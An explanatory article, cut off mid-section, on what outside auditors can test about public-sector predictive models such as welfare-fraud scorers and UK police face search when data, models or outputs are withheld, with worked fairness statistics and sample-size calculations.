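# Opaque-box auditing of deployed predictive models: what auditors can test when data, models and outputs are withheld

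## What an audit needs and what can be withheld

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an automated system against stated criteria, done to hold someone accountable for what the system does. Many of the systems that outsiders most want to test are predictive models used by public bodies. These models use data about a person to estimate, for example, how likely it is that a benefit claim is fraudulent or that a defendant will reoffend. Officials then treat people differently depending on the estimate. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of a UK Home Office system for processing visa applications, which turned out to be biased against applicants of certain nationalities.

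Outside auditors usually depend on the organisation they are testing for the material they need, and the organisation often refuses some or all of it. How much they can still find out depends on which material they lack.

A benefits office, for example, might use a model to score its current claimants for fraud, flag everyone whose score passes a threshold, and have an investigator open a file on each person flagged. An auditor would want the inputs, meaning the data the model uses about each claimant (age, rent, household, how long the claim has run), and the outputs, meaning the scores and flags. To judge whether a flag was right, the auditor also needs ground truth, meaning whether the person had committed fraud. To compare how the model treats men and women, or people born in the country and people born abroad, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group.

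The developers fitted the model to past cases, called the training data. The fitting produced numbers called parameters, and anyone who has these and the code can run the model. The documentation covers the reasons for choices, such as where the office set the threshold, and the results of the office's own tests. The auditor also needs to know what officials do with a score, because the same flag could lead to a phone call or freeze somebody's payments.

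The office can hand over any of these items and withhold the rest, or it may not have them. It may have no record of claimants' ethnic origin, for example, and it can't know whether a claim was correct if nobody checked it. Even when outcomes are recorded, they depend on how someone defined them. An overpayment can result from fraud or from an honest mistake on a form, and recording both under one category changes what counts as a correct prediction.

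### Who the auditor is

Internal auditors work for the organisation whose model they test, contracted auditors are paid by it for the audit, and external auditors are neither employed nor paid by it. The established terms, which *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out, divide audits less neatly. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract examines the product or hires someone to do so. For example, a city buying facial recognition might have it tested for bias before paying. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body that usually works to fixed standards, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. Under this convention, journalists, academics and non-profit groups who expose a faulty model are not conducting an audit.

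Raji and colleagues admit that the term "third-party" is used inconsistently. Some people apply it even to a consultant paid by the audited company, and others treat it as a synonym for "external". Zaccour and colleagues keep it for auditors with no ties to the organisation, typically researchers or journalists, which makes it mean the same as "external".

Public bodies also complicate the scheme slightly. A benefits office that bought its model from a vendor can commission a second-party audit of the vendor's product. But from a claimant's perspective, the office also needs auditing, because it chose the threshold for flagging cases and decided what happens to flagged cases.

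Independence matters because the people closest to a model have reasons to overlook some of its faults. In an example from Raji and colleagues, developers of policing software naturally focus on the police who use it, while the people being policed may want something different from it. Auditors hired by a company can do honest work and still lose control of how it is reported. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product, and HireVue's involvement in publishing the audit made the reporting worse.

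Unfortunately, more independent auditors tend to get less access. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) match kinds of auditor to the access they typically get. Internal teams see everything, trusted third parties see part of the inside, and outside researchers and civil society can only try inputs and look at the outputs. Regulators are an exception in principle, since they are independent and may see part or all of the inside. In practice, data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit a model, yet may lack the resources and typically choose other forms of investigation, as Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe in *Access Denied*, the full study behind the summary quoted earlier. In other industries, from finance to nursing homes, every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives the auditor some route to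 confidential information.

### Opaque, translucent and full access

An auditor with opaque-box access sees at most the model's inputs and outputs. Translucent-box access gives a partial view of the model, such as the scores behind the flags, the list of inputs, the type of model or some of the code. Full access means the model file with its parameters, the code, the training data and the documentation. Outsiders very rarely get full access. The best-known exception is Rotterdam, which released its welfare-fraud model to journalists.

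Most of the literature uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box instead. Both sets of terms come from software testing. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* lists clear-box, glass-box and transparent-box testing as other names for examining a program's internal workings, in contrast to black-box testing of what the program does. Course notes from the University of Houston-Clear Lake, *Module 6 Software Testing*, give closed-box as another name for black-box and translucent as another name for grey-box.

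"Black box" and "white box" are odd metaphors because a white box is just as opaque as a black one, as a software tester at DevelopSense complains. The University of Washington's *IT Inclusive Language Guide*, last updated in June 2025, suggests "clear/opaque" instead because of the racial overtones of black and white. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends no change, on the ground that "blackbox" refers only to opacity. Whichever guide is right, "clear" and "opaque" are easier to follow.

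Auditors borrowed terms such as "black box" from software testing, where black-box testing is a method. A software tester may well have the code but choose to work from the outside, and can run the program either way. For an auditor, the opaque box is a restriction imposed by someone else, who may also forbid running the program. This difference seems to explain much of the disagreement over where to draw the lines between the terms.

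Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stay closest to testers' usage. An auditor with black-box access designs inputs, sends them to the system and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access gives full internal access, including the ability to train the model further. They class access to code, documentation and training data separately, as outside-the-box access, so their white-box access is only part of full access as defined above. Zaccour and colleagues apply "black-box" to an auditor who has only a sample of past inputs and outputs and has never sent the model anything, which would not count as black-box access under the stricter definition.

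*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses "glass-box" and "black-box" in a second sense, to describe whether people can follow a model's logic once they have the model in front of them. An auditor can therefore have full access to a black-box model, or opaque-box access to a glass-box one. Readers who see the phrase "black-box audit" have to check what the auditor was able to do.

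### A scale with seven levels

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, consider the usual division into black-box and white-box too crude. Their scheme is the most fine-grained of these, and each level adds something to the one before.

| Level | What the auditor has | Fairness test at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and guidelines; no use of the model | A checklist |
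| 2. Model access ("black-box") | Can send the model invented inputs; perhaps the names and ranges of the variables | A search for inputs that provoke unfair results |
| 3. Input access | Also the inputs from the training data | How often each group gets a positive prediction |
| 4. Outcome access ("grey-box") | Also the ground truth for those cases | How often the model errs for each group |
| 5. Parameter control | Also the parameters, which the auditor can change | How stable the fairness figures are |
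| 6. Learning goal | Also the objective the developers trained the model to meet | What fairness costs in predictive performance |
| 7. "White-box" | Also the type of model and every remaining detail | How the developers chose and built the model |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for the benefits office. At level 3, an auditor can run real claimants through the model and count the flags in each group. The auditor needs level 4, which adds the truth about each claim, to count how many of those flags were mistakes. The names given to the levels do little to show this difference. Koshiyama and colleagues note that some authors call level 4 "black-box" because the auditor still doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters.

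They also apply the scale to legislation, placing the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, at level 1 and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, at level 4. The second placement is debatable because, by their own table, level 3 is enough if the aim is to compare how often each group gets selected.

The scale has two larger problems for anyone auditing a public body. First, it puts the levels in a single order that real disclosures don't follow. The type of model comes last, at level 7, but an agency may well announce it early because it reveals little. An auditor who had all the parameters at level 5 could also probably work out the type of model. Second, and more seriously, everyone from level 2 upward can query the model, meaning they can send it inputs of their choice and see what it returns. An auditor who has ten years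 of recorded decisions but can't query the model has no place on the scale. Yet Zaccour and colleagues found that in published audits of public-sector algorithms, auditors most often had a sample of inputs and outputs that they could only observe.

### Three situations behind one opaque box

Opaque-box access covers three quite different situations.

In one situation, the auditor can query the model. The testing vocabulary was made for this situation, and its advantage is control. The auditor can invent a claimant, change only the postcode and see whether the flag changes. On their own, these queries don't show who the real claimants are or how often such a case occurs. A benefits model also has no public web page where outsiders can submit claims, so someone inside the office has to agree to the queries.

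Sometimes the auditor has only records of past inputs and outputs, or just totals by group. These show what happened to real people, but the auditor can't choose the cases or vary them. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending, using individual records obtained through a public records request. Totals alone can also provide evidence. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the Dutch tax administration's model for detecting fraud in childcare allowance. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the institute could not query the model and had no data on individuals, only confusion matrices, which count a model's right and wrong positive and negative predictions. Comparing these across groups still produced evidence of indirect discrimination by the government that was used in legal proceedings.

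In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net examined the family allowance fund's fraud model with neither query access nor records of outcomes. It built a replica from what little it knew of the model's specification and tested the replica on invented typical claimants. Strictly speaking, this was a translucent box without outputs, so an auditor can know something about a model's internals without having its outputs, or have the outputs without knowing the internals. Zaccour and colleagues divide the cases slightly differently in their experiments: totals only, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them.

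### Four figures from one office

Suppose the benefits office runs its model over two groups of 1,000 claimants each, and 50 people in each group have committed fraud. The model flags 100 people in group A and 160 in group B, and in each group 30 of the flags are correct. Subtraction gives the remaining entries in each group's confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraud (true positives) | 30 | 30 |
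| Flagged, no fraud (false positives) | 70 | 130 |
| Not flagged, fraud (false negatives) | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no fraud (true negatives) | 880 | 820 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The simplest comparison is the statistical parity difference, the gap between the groups in the share who receive a positive prediction. Here it is 16% minus 10%, or 6 percentage points. In a fraud model, a positive prediction flags someone for suspected fraud, so group B is worse off.

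The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the model flags. Each group has 950 honest claimants. The model flags 70 of them in group A (7.4%) and 130 in group B (13.7%), so an honest claimant in group B is nearly twice as likely to face an investigation. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 30 out of 100 in group A (30%) and 30 out of 160 in group B (18.75%). Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real frauds that the model catches, which is 30 out of 50 (60%) in both groups.

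The head of the office could say that the model detects fraud equally well in both groups, a claimants' association could reply that it wrongly flags people in group B at almost twice the rate of the other group, and both would be correct. The association has the better case in this example, because fraud is no more common in group B and the 60 extra flags there identify no additional fraud.

Some auditors prefer a single number, such as the average odds difference, which Koshiyama and colleagues give as a common measure of equal opportunity. It is the mean of the gaps in false positive rates and recall, which here is (6.3 + 0) / 2, or about 3.2 points. This average can mislead when the two gaps have opposite signs, because they offset each other. If the model had caught only 27 of group B's frauds and still wrongly flagged 130 people, group B would have fared worse on both measures, but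 the average odds difference would have dropped to 0.2 points.

Matters get harder when fraud is not equally common. Change the example so that group B contains 80 real frauds, and let 48 of its 160 flags be correct. Precision is now 30% in both groups and recall is 60% in both. But group B has 920 honest claimants and the model flags 112 of them, a false positive rate of 12.2% against 7.4% in group A. No adjustment removes that gap while the other figures stay equal, because the four counts tie the measures together. If p is the share of real frauds in a group, then

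$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

and two groups with the same precision and recall but a different p must have different false positive rates.

In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica pointed to higher false positive rates for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Calibration in this sense is closely related to equal precision. Vadlamani and colleagues draw the lesson that without a clear specification of fairness, two analyses of the same data may reach opposite conclusions. An auditor should therefore choose the fairness measure before seeing the numbers and explain the choice.

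### Which refusal blocks which figure

| Figure | Group A | Group B | What the auditor must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 10% | 16% | Flags and group membership |
| Precision | 30% | 18.75% | Also ground truth for the people flagged |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 13.7% | Also the number of honest people among those not flagged |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | Also the number of frauds among those not flagged |

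If the office withholds the outputs, the auditor can't calculate any of the four figures without regenerating the flags by querying the model or running a copy. If it withholds group membership, the auditor can calculate the figures only for everyone combined: 13% flagged, precision of 23.1%, a false positive rate of 10.5%, and recall of 60%. These combined figures give no sign of a disparity between groups. Guessing the groups from names or addresses is a poor substitute, and Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research that found such proxies unreliable for measuring disparities.

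Without any ground truth, the auditor can compute only the 6-point statistical parity difference. The auditor cannot distinguish the original office from the altered one with 80 frauds in group B, because both flag 10% of one group and 16% of the other. More often, the office has ground truth only for the people it flags, because it investigates only them. This is usually called selective labels. The auditor can then compute precision but not recall, because nobody knows about the 20 frauds in each group that the model missed. The exact false positive rate can't be computed either, because its denominator, the number of people who did not commit fraud, is unknown.

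An auditor can compute all four figures from the eight counts in the confusion matrices, without the training data, code, parameters or documentation. This is the best argument for accepting opaque-box access. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access keeps auditors from studying the parts of a system separately, and that a system may pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its underlying reasoning. In *black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor, replies that an audit is meant to decide whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the problem should find out exactly what went wrong and when.

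That seems partly right for the benefits office. An auditor who can show 13.7% against 7.4% has a finding, whatever the code looks like. But the reply assumes that the auditor has the counts, and ground truth is often missing. The office could also answer that the gap comes from some legitimate difference between the claims, and the auditor would need at least the inputs to test that.

Auditors need counts of a model's decisions by group even when they can see how the model works. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a hand-written rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can understand the rule, but it may still discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. An auditor who had only the code could easily overlook the rule, whereas a count of refusals by sex would show its effect.

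These figures don't show what officials do with the score. The 130 honest people flagged in group B may never hear about it if investigators close most of the mistaken files after a short look, but 130 households lose their income if the office stops payment on the day of the flag. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to see the office's procedures or talk to its staff to tell them apart.

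## Testing a model by sending it queries

An auditor who can query the benefits office's model can test a claim about it by experiment, choosing inputs, sending them to the model and checking whether the outputs support the claim. For example, to test the claim that the model flags people born abroad no more often than people born in the country, the auditor would sample claimants from both groups, submit their details and compare the shares flagged.

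One query can be enough to refute a claim. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of a flight-search site whose owner promises to rank flights by price. A single page of results that lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one shows that the owner has broken the promise. Fairness audits usually test claims about rates, which requires many queries and some statistics.

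Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, and so can the same training method, so an auditor can't infer from either what the deployed model does. Querying also lets the office keep the code and the personal data to itself. Auditors can query a model before or after launch, and can reuse the same test if the developers switch to another type of model. Cen and Alur also describe the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that holds only if the office has connected the auditor to the deployed model and doesn't alter its answers.

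### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur turn the final decision into a hypothesis test. Write f for the model and g(f) for the amount by which it breaks a rule, so that the model complies when g(f) is zero or less. If the rule lets the flag rates of groups A and B differ by at most η, then

$$g(f) = |P(\text{flag} \mid A) - P(\text{flag} \mid B)| - \eta$$

The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that g(f) ≤ 0 and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Before sending any queries, the auditor must fix a decision rule, a tolerance for error and assumptions about where the inputs come from. Without those assumptions, nobody can calculate the rule's error rate.

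The test can wrongly indicate that an office's model breaks the rule when it complies. The significance level, usually 5%, caps the chance of this error. The test can also miss a model that breaks the rule, and its power is the chance of detecting such a model. Statisticians call the first error a false positive, but it is separate from the model's own false positives.

A rejection at the 5% level means only that, if the model complied, evidence this strong against it would turn up in at most one audit in twenty. It doesn't mean that the model is 95% likely to be unfair, and it doesn't explain the gap. A failure to reject establishes even less, because the model may be fair or the auditor may have sent too few queries.

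New York City's rules for hiring tools have this problem. They require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit, but as Cen and Alur point out, a result is significant only if it rejects the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, more data will not produce a significant result. Presuming compliance also gives employers a reason to release as little data as the rules allow, since a small sample will rarely overturn the presumption.

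Cen and Alur propose reversing the hypotheses where the burden on the auditor is too heavy. The auditor then presumes that the model breaks the rule, and the office must supply evidence that it doesn't. If the model's true rate of flagging is 10% for both groups, the office needs about 3,850 queries per group to show that the gap is under 2 percentage points, at 5% significance and 80% power.

Auditors usually make more than one comparison, and each extra one increases the chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding. Cen and Alur note that their framework leaves this problem open, and that it gets worse when auditors choose tests based on the results of earlier audits.

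### How many queries are enough

In the benefits example the model flags 10% of group A and 16% of group B. Suppose these rates hold across a large caseload, the rule allows no gap at all (η = 0), and the auditor draws claimants at random from each group. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of queries needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.090 + 0.134)}{0.06^2} \approx 490$$

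where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. With 490 queries per group, the auditor rejects the presumption of compliance when the two shares differ by more than about 4.2 points. A true gap of 6 points will clear that bar four times in five.

Smaller audits are mostly a waste of effort here. With 100 queries per group, the auditor would miss the same gap about three times in four, and the office could then publicise a clean result. Smaller gaps take many more queries to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting 10% against 13% takes about 1,770 queries per group. If the rule tolerates a gap of 2 points, the number needed for the original 6-point gap rises to about 1,100 per group, because only 4 of the 6 points count as a breach.

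A computer can easily handle these quantities, and the formula doesn't depend on the model's size or complexity. Finding a thousand or more realistic claimants to send to the model is the hard part.

Random queries can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the model misreads one unusual kind of pension as undeclared income and flags everyone who receives it. If the true rate of such failures is p, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So an auditor who sends 1,000 random queries and finds no failure can say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In an office with 200,000 claimants, the model could still be treating almost 600 people wrongly.

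According to Le Merrer and colleagues, auditors who find no failures in N queries usually conclude that the failure rate is below 1/N. That bound is too low. If a fault affects one claimant in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 random queries has a 37% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects one claimant in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random queries, and must also recognise that the answer is wrong.

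An auditor can be certain how a model behaves only by trying every possible input. Le Merrer and colleagues consider this infeasible for current algorithms, and it is for any model that takes images as input. But a predictive model with 20 yes-or-no fields has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, and an auditor with unrestricted queries could run them all. For models between these extremes, the auditor can choose each query based on earlier answers, which Cen and Alur recommend because it increases statistical power. But the failure rate among queries chosen this way is no longer an estimate of the failure rate among real claimants.

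### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Auditors can learn more from each query by sending queries in pairs. The method comes from studies of discrimination by people. In the best-known one, which Cen and Alur describe in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Identical résumés got 50% more callbacks on average when the name sounded white than when it sounded African-American.

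The auditor submits the same claimant to the model twice, changing only one field, such as country of birth. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a changed flag shows that country of birth made the difference for that claimant, and no significance test is needed. Where the law forbids any use of the attribute, one such pair may be enough to prove a violation. The share of randomly drawn claimants whose flag changes shows how often the attribute matters.

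Paired queries can completely miss discrimination that works through other inputs. Suppose the office's model has no field for group membership but relies heavily on whether a claimant has moved house in the past two years. It flags 30% of recent movers and 5% of everyone else. In group A, 20% of people have moved recently, compared with 44% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent movers | 20% | 44% |
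| Flagged, as recent movers (30% of them) | 6.0% | 13.2% |
| Flagged, as others (5% of them) | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Total flagged | 10% | 16% |

The whole 6-point gap exists, but switching a claimant from group A to group B will never change a flag, because group isn't an input to the model. The auditor could instead compare paired claimants who differ in whether they moved recently, and would find many pairs with different flags. That would show that moving house affects the model's output, but not that the effect falls mainly on group B. To show that, the auditor has to know how often people in each group move.

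An auditor who changes several fields together, to turn a typical member of A into a typical member of B, has the same need. The auditor must also judge which differences belong to the group. The office and its critics would argue about whether a history of recent moves is a legitimate sign of fraud risk or a stand-in for being foreign-born.

### What the auditor has to know already

Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) observe in *Fade to grey* that many academic audits described as opaque-box rely on inside knowledge, though the method supposedly requires none. These audits assume that the auditor knows the input space, meaning which fields the model takes and which values it allows. They also commonly assume that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. YouTube's recommendation system takes thousands of input features, and researchers who study it through fake user accounts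 can vary only a fraction of them.

The second assumption does the most damage when it is false. Suppose an auditor of the model above has no real claimants to test and invents some, making half of each group recent movers. The model then flags 17.5% of each group. Although every query returned the model's true output, the auditor reports no disparity while the office continues to flag 16% of one group and 10% of the other.

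Cen and Alur also think, on statistical grounds, that an auditor testing a tool under the New York hiring law needs little more than query access and the distribution of people on whom to test it. The city's rules allow invented test data when there isn't enough historical data, but give no guidance on how to generate it.

Le Merrer and Tredan see a trade-off in filling these gaps. Each fact the auditor learns about the model saves queries, but it limits the audit to one kind of model and makes the auditor depend on what the operator chose to disclose. They recommend that auditors assume as little as possible and use legal means to verify the rest, such as powers to obtain data from the operator's servers. For a benefits office, an auditor seems to need at least the list of fields and a description of the caseload.

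Using real claimants' data solves the population problem but creates a legal one. Le Merrer and colleagues, working mainly from French law, distinguish two kinds of audit. "Bobby" audits, named after the constable on patrol, check a fixed rule. "Sherlock" audits are open-ended investigations in which the auditor crafts inputs to build an imitation of the model. A breach of a fixed rule is easier to use in court, but a judge may throw out the evidence if the auditor had no right to process the personal data. Crafted inputs avoid that risk but carry less weight as proof. In both cases, an auditor without permission from the law or the operator may be prosecuted.

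### The test of UK police face search

In December 2025 the Home Office published a query test of a face-search system that every UK police force uses. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, searches for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, so the laboratory was a contracted auditor.

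The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used 3,914 images of 401 volunteers, recruited through agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The images included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory compared them with roughly 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, about 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White).

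The laboratory ran two kinds of search with each volunteer's images. In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's own custody-style picture, so the software should have found it. In the other 3,914, that picture was missing, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. The laboratory measured the share of searches in which the software found the right person (the hit rate) and the share in which it returned at least one candidate when the right person was absent (the false match rate).

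The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches when no similarity threshold was set. But without a threshold it always returns somebody, even when the person being searched for isn't in the database. Police therefore set a threshold, and the software returns only candidates who score above it. Each false match rate below is for searches with photographs of people from one group.

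| Threshold | Hit rate, all | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
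| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed more people. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers.

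A false match harms someone in the custody database, who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group.

The evidence is strong for the ethnic differences in false matches (p < 0.001) and for the difference between Black women and Black men. It is weaker for other findings, including the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025). The National Physical Laboratory judged corrections for multiple testing unnecessary, but it reported twelve main comparisons, and the overall difference between women and men would not be significant if the 5% threshold were divided by twelve.

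The sample is also effectively smaller than 3,914 searches, because searches using pictures of the same face tend to succeed or fail together. The laboratory gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall false match rate at 0.80, about twice what independent searches would produce, so the sample is equivalent to about a thousand independent searches. There were 60 Black women in the sample, and the 9.9% figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

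The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Black women had almost 100 times more false positives than White women at certain settings. This matches the measured rates at a setting of 0.80, which were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. But the standard error for White women is as large as the rate, which suggests that the rate rests on a single volunteer, so the true ratio could be far from 100. At 0.70, the measured ratio is about five. The difference in percentage points is much safer to quote.

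The practical effect of these results depends on the threshold police use. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey, but an outsider can narrow it down. The Home Office states that at the operational setting the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, and the false match rate for Black women under test conditions is at least about 10%, which the official summary describes as a problem "in a limited set of circumstances".

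Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

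The laboratory repeats the mistake in New York's rules by counting a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a setting of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. The test included too few people for that difference to be significant, so the software would pass, and testing even fewer people would have made passing easier. The Home Office's assurance that it has bought a replacement with "no significant demographic variation" at usable settings should be treated with the same caution.

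The test may also not closely resemble police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, but police inspectors reported in November 2026 that officers were submitting blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

The live database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that in the laboratory's later test of a different product, the false match rate rose from 0.002% to 0.017% when the watchlist grew from 1,800 faces to 18,000. At any given threshold, police searches probably produce more false matches than the test did.

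The National Physical Laboratory also calculated how the mix of people in the photographs affects the results. With equal numbers of searches for all six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 4%. With searches in proportion to arrests, their shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that who the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. But Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests it used, so their 9% share of wrong candidates was still about nine times their share of searches.

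The results also do not apply to other software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9. Essex Police had quoted an accuracy figure for its live system that came from a test of another company's product.

The laboratory deliberately left out the officers who check each candidate. The Home Office relies on these officers as the safeguard, since two people are supposed to review every match before anyone acts on it. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match is a lead, not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match.

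Despite these limits, the laboratory knew who was in every photograph, so it could tell right answers from wrong ones. An auditor who invents a benefit claimant can see whether a fraud model flags the person, but not whether the flag is correct, because there is no fact about whether an invented claimant committed fraud. Queries alone can therefore reveal a gap in flag rates, but not in false positive rates.

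### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues think opaque-box audits are inadequate for reasons besides sample size. Much of their evidence concerns language models and image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of their argument applies to a model that scores benefit claims. Cathy O'Neil, an auditor who writes the blog mathbabe, rejects all five of their objections.

Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from outputs alone. Auditors rely on hunches about which inputs matter, and miss failures that typical test sets don't trigger. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything without further assumptions. mathbabe answers that her audits use historical data, not invented inputs. She gets all the data she can from the company or a regulator and looks at how the system treated actual people.

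Testing a model on historical cases is a good way to audit it, but query access alone isn't enough, because someone has to hand over the data. Past cases also can't reveal a fault that no claimant has yet triggered. Casper and colleagues' objection is weak for average rates, though. With 490 random claimants per group, the auditor will probably detect the 6-point gap however complicated the model is, and random sampling provides the assumption needed for the guarantee. The objection holds for rare faults, unless the model has so few possible inputs that the auditor can try them all.

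Their warning about misleading passes is more convincing. Results depend on how the auditor designs the inputs, and developers who know the test can adjust the model's answers to it. O'Neil doesn't care what the model's reasoning looks like as long as it consistently passes a battery of tests. Using several tests does help, because the model that flags recent movers passes paired queries but fails a comparison of flag rates on real claimants.

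A model that passes both tests once may not pass them consistently. If the two groups happened to move house equally often this year, the model would pass, but it would start to fail once one group began moving more. An auditor who could see how heavily the model weighs recent moves would know to watch for that. With queries alone, the auditor has to think of testing that field or keep repeating the audit.

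The complaint that queries don't locate the cause of a failure matters less. O'Neil sees a conflict of interest in having auditors fix what they find, since they would be tempted to look for problems they could fix. The police case supports her to some extent, because raising the threshold reduced the disparity without anyone having to know why the software confused some faces more than others. Courts may want more, however. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent, and no set of queries reveals what the developers intended.

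O'Neil is least convincing on explanations. Casper and colleagues say that methods for explaining a decision from queries often pick out the wrong inputs. She replies that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. An auditor can do that, but a claimant whose payments have stopped needs to know which entry on the form to dispute. Paired queries that differ in one entry can help by showing which single change would have avoided the flag, though the result applies only to that claimant and may miss two entries that matter only in combination.

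## Auditing from records of past decisions

Many auditors cannot query the model. The office gives them either records of past decisions or only totals by group. The records have one row per claimant, showing the inputs, the score, the flag and perhaps the result of an investigation.

If the records cover the whole caseload, the gap between 16% flagged in group B and 10% in group A has no sampling error. Auditors can calculate it from just the number of cases and the number flagged in each group.

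An auditor needs individual rows to explain the gap. Suppose the benefits model relies on house moves, and the auditor splits the claimants by whether they moved recently. In both groups, the model flagged 30% of movers and 5% of everyone else, so the difference in how often the two groups move accounts for the whole gap. This doesn't prove that the model uses house moves. It might use the length of the tenancy, which is short for anyone who has just moved, and the auditor could tell which only by querying the model or inspecting it. If the office had deleted the field on moves, the auditor would see the model flagging people in group B more often than apparently identical people in group A, and might wrongly conclude that the model uses group membership.

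Auditors can also learn little from records about cases that haven't come up. If nobody in the records received both a disability payment and a foreign pension, the auditor can't tell how the model would treat someone who did. If the developers replaced the model in March, January's decisions came from the old one. Some offices log only what the caseworker decided after seeing the model's flag. A disparity in those decisions affects claimants, but the auditor can't tell how much of it comes from the model.

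### When only flagged claims are investigated

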